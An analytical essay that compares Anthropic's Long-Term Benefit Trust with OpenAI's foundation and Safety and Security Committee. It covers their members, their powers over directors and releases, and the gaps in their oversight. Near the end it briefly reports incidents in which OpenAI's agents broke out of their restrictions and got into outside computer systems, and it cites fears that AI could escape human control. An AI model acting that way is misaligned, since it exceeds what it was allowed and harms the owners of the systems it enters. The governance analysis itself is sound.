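The trust had four members and one empty seat in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, led the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

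Bernanke has used a dormant power in a real crisis, which most trustees never do. He also knows the harm that explaining a decision late can do, because his account of why the Fed let Lehman Brothers fail changed over time. Shah has run a large organisation, and Fontaine and Stubbs know how governments handle security threats.

None of the four appears to have made a career in AI research. Stubbs comes closest, as he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, but using AI well in a university is a different subject from judging whether a safety test was too short. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and judging by these backgrounds he is right. The trust could fill this gap with its own technical staff, but it is unknown whether it has any.

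The Trust used to have more expertise of this kind. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was a trustee until April 2024, when he left for a government post. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, had left four months earlier to avoid possible conflicts of interest. A comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* records both departures, which left three trustees. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models, was joining, but he was not among the trustees in October. Of the five people who served in 2023, only Shah remained.

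Trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees in office elect their successors. The company therefore doesn't control appointments, unless the unpublished agreements allow it to. But a year is far too short to give trustees the independence and institutional memory that come with long, non-renewable terms.

The trustees own no Anthropic stock, which deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) notes that Stubbs had helped Harvard get access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. This seems a minor concern, since he was acting for a customer and had given up the role. It would be more serious if he still took part in Harvard's decisions about buying from Anthropic, and he remains on a faculty committee on generative AI.

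### What the trustees know and what they have done

Trustees reportedly receive Anthropic's reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before the company releases it, and the company consults them on changes to its safety policy. This gives them better notice than OpenAI's directors had of ChatGPT. But management writes these reports, so they have the weaknesses of any official briefing. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports could correct some of those weaknesses, provided the trustees see the reviews unredacted.

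The board is another channel for information. Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust, make up its committee on safety and risk. As directors, they can ask managers for documents that a trustee might have trouble getting. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which is useful experience in deciding whether a product is safe enough when the tests are incomplete and the company wants to sell it.

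Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has appointed directors, but there are no public reports of it removing one. Trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on releasing Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Outsiders cannot tell whether the advice changed anything without a dated record of what the company planned beforehand. It is unknown whether the trustees have ever rehearsed a dispute with the company.

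### The argument over Anthropic's design

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as a way to commit a company to safety while investors still earn a profit. Defenders think the trust works best unnoticed, because the directors it appoints can consider the public in hundreds of ordinary decisions, long before a crisis. The trustees can also change the board one seat at a time, without the kind of sudden dismissal that failed at OpenAI. A body that vetoed launches would need to understand each one in detail, and might become a second, less informed management team.

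Critics reply that the trustees' power is useful only if they can exercise it. The trustees have to learn of a danger from the company, persuade all four of their directors, and hope that the founders and employees do not overrule them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the sale of shares to the public to put increasing pressure on the structure. A trustee who delays a product can now cause a fall in the share price that millions of people see.

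Both sides are describing the same power over appointments, which works slowly. It can change a company's direction over a year or two if the trustees choose directors with care, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch that is days away. The simplest remedy would be to keep the trust as it is and add a narrow right to delay a release for 14 days, so that the trustees could act in time without dismissing anyone.

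### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's non-profit already has a power of that kind. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Fortune (2026) reports that the foundation appoints every director of the corporation.

OpenAI needed the change to raise money, but state attorneys general supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop it. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, negotiated conditions instead. They announced the terms on 28 October 2025:

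- The foundation has the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave shareholders' profits out of account.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
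- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see the safety information that its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, have to be people who are not on the company's board.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of major changes in how the company governs itself.

On paper, OpenAI's rule about profits is stricter than Anthropic's, which requires directors to balance profit against the public purpose even on questions of safety. If an OpenAI shareholder sued because a delay had cost him money, he would have little to argue, because the directors were not allowed to consider that loss.

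The agreements also give two elected attorneys general, who have legal staff, a reason to watch the foundation, and they could demand an explanation if it neglected its duties. But they have many other cases, and they are more likely to act after a scandal than in the two days before a launch. Anthropic's trust has no publicly known equivalent. Its designers wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but these are the parties most likely to benefit when the trustees do nothing.

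### Directors on both boards

The foundation's power to remove the company's directors is weaker than it looks, because the two boards have mostly the same members. When the new structure began, every foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the chair of the Safety and Security Committee.

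Suppose the foundation has nine directors, of whom seven also sit on the company's board. To remove the company's board, the two outsiders would need three more votes for a majority, all from directors voting to dismiss themselves. The seven would also have to admit that they had supervised the company badly.

Overlap between the two boards lets the foundation's directors hear about problems at the company without waiting for a briefing. In Adams and Ferreira's model, managers tell more to a board they regard as friendly. But overlap also makes the foundation's board less independent, because a director who approved a launch as a member of the company's board is unlikely to judge it reckless later as a member of the foundation's.

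The balance shifted slightly in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. If he stays off the company's board, he is the second outsider that the attorneys general required, in place about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, while working at OpenAI. He also used to be one of Anthropic's trustees.

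In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) sees a meaningful risk that AI will soon irreversibly escape human control, and says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He asks outsiders to judge AI companies by behaviour and results that they can verify. Kolter and Christiano give the committee at least two members who can tell when a safety test is weak, so it seems to have more technical knowledge than Anthropic's trust.

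### Who decides on a release

Under the safety framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he names then decides whether to go ahead. The Safety and Security Committee can review and reverse that decision. Altman was briefly a member of the committee in 2024 but left that September, so he no longer reviews his own decisions there.

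Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, a model that OpenAI launched in early September. This could mean that the committee must approve every major release, so none goes out if it fails to meet, or only that it has the right to object, so releases go ahead unless it does. The framework suggests the right to object, in which case a missing quorum or a member who does not respond has the same effect as consent.

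Another question is how early the committee can step in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, use inside the company and release to the public as separate stages. Christiano's main worry is that models will soon do AI research and speed up the development of their successors, which they could do without being released. OpenAI has predicted that this research could be fully automated within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years.

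A power to halt releases would not address that danger, but the attorneys general's terms also let the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models and require safety measures during development. The committee should ask its own lawyer, before an emergency, whether "safety measures" would include an order to stop using a model internally. Anthropic's trust has a similar gap, since the company has to give notice when it transfers a capable model but may not have to when it uses one internally.

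There is little evidence of these powers being used. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Sizov notes that Kolter had also not commented publicly on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions and got into outside computer systems.

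It is reasonable to keep decisions about a single launch confidential, because announcing a delay could reveal a weakness to attackers. Confidentiality is harder to defend for three-year totals of the releases the committee has reviewed, questioned and delayed, because the totals would not identify any single release.

### Whether bad news reaches the committee

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, and the following week they wrote an open letter to the committee. Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals and the company's explanation of them have made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. Two of the three had helped investigate an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one had been the technical contact there for METR.

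The letter gives one side of a dispute, and it acknowledges that several versions of events were circulating. Whoever is right, the dismissals matter to the committee because they could make employees afraid to report dangers. If ten employees know of a danger and fear cuts each one's chance of reporting it from 15 percent to 5 percent, the committee's chance of hearing about it falls from 80 percent to 40 percent. The committee would have the same formal powers as before and no way of noticing that it was hearing less.

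The committee's response to the letter, if any, is unknown. The committee could interview a random sample of safety staff without managers present, and publish the rules on what employees may tell outside evaluators. Either step would be a modest, visible use of its authority.

The committee may soon have better sources. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include procedures for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Their value to the committee depends on whether the assessors can report findings to it directly, before managers have had a chance to dispute them.

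### The argument over OpenAI's design

The case for OpenAI's design is that the committee can stop a launch without dismissing anybody, so it can prevent one mistake without threatening the company's survival. The committee's chair has no seat on the company's board, two of its members know the technology well, and the company's directors may not use lost profits as an argument. Two state governments have the terms in writing.

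However, critics can object that this oversight depends heavily on people close to management. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, Altman sits on both boards, and the committee is not known to have refused him anything. The foundation can replace the committee's members, so a chair who halted an important launch might soon be replaced.

Fortune describes a paper with a broader criticism that applies to both companies. The paper argues that "guardians", people with power over a company but no financial stake in it, can harm investors and the mission at the same time. Its main example is OpenAI's 2023 board, because Altman stayed and the directors and researchers who worried most about safety left.

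That is a fair account of what happened, and anyone designing such a body should take it seriously, but it is less convincing as an argument against guardians in general. The 2023 directors were poorly prepared, and better preparation might have changed the result. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without them, either. The paper's argument is strongest against bodies whose only real power is dismissal, so it is a greater problem for Anthropic's trust than for OpenAI's committee.

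### How the two compare

An overseer's weakest step limits it most, so the two bodies should work on different problems during the years when they don't need to use their powers. Anthropic's trust is probably weakest at reaching a decision in time, because the trustees need a board vote to halt anything. OpenAI's committee is probably weakest in its willingness to act against colleagues and, after the dismissals, perhaps also in the information it receives. The table describes both bodies as of autumn 2026.

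| Question | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's foundation and its Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Elect and remove four of seven directors (documented). Advise the company (reported). | Appoint and remove all the company's directors, require safety measures and halt a release (documented). |
| When may it act? | At its own discretion, as far as the charter shows (reported). | Even if the company's risk thresholds would allow a release (documented). |
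| Who can override it? | Founders and employees together (reported). Holders of 85 percent of shares (unconfirmed). Other terms of the trust agreement (unknown). | The foundation's board, by changing the committee's members (likely, but the exact rules are unknown). |
| Who are the members? | Four trustees and one vacancy, none with a career in AI research. One of the trust's four board seats was also empty (reported). | At least two technical experts (reported). Most of the foundation's directors were also on the company's board in 2025 (documented). |
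| What does it learn? | Reports on models before release (reported). Notice of certain transfers (reported). | Its chair may attend the company's board meetings and see safety information (documented). Staff may now be afraid to speak (reported). |
| Has it practised? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who would back it? | Its directors have a legal duty to consider the public (documented). How staff would vote in a dispute is unknown. | Two attorneys general hold the company to written terms (documented). Whether staff would obey a halt is unknown. |
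| Has it used its power? | It has appointed directors (documented). No removal reported. | It reviewed the o1 model (documented). Whether it has ever halted or delayed a release is unknown. |
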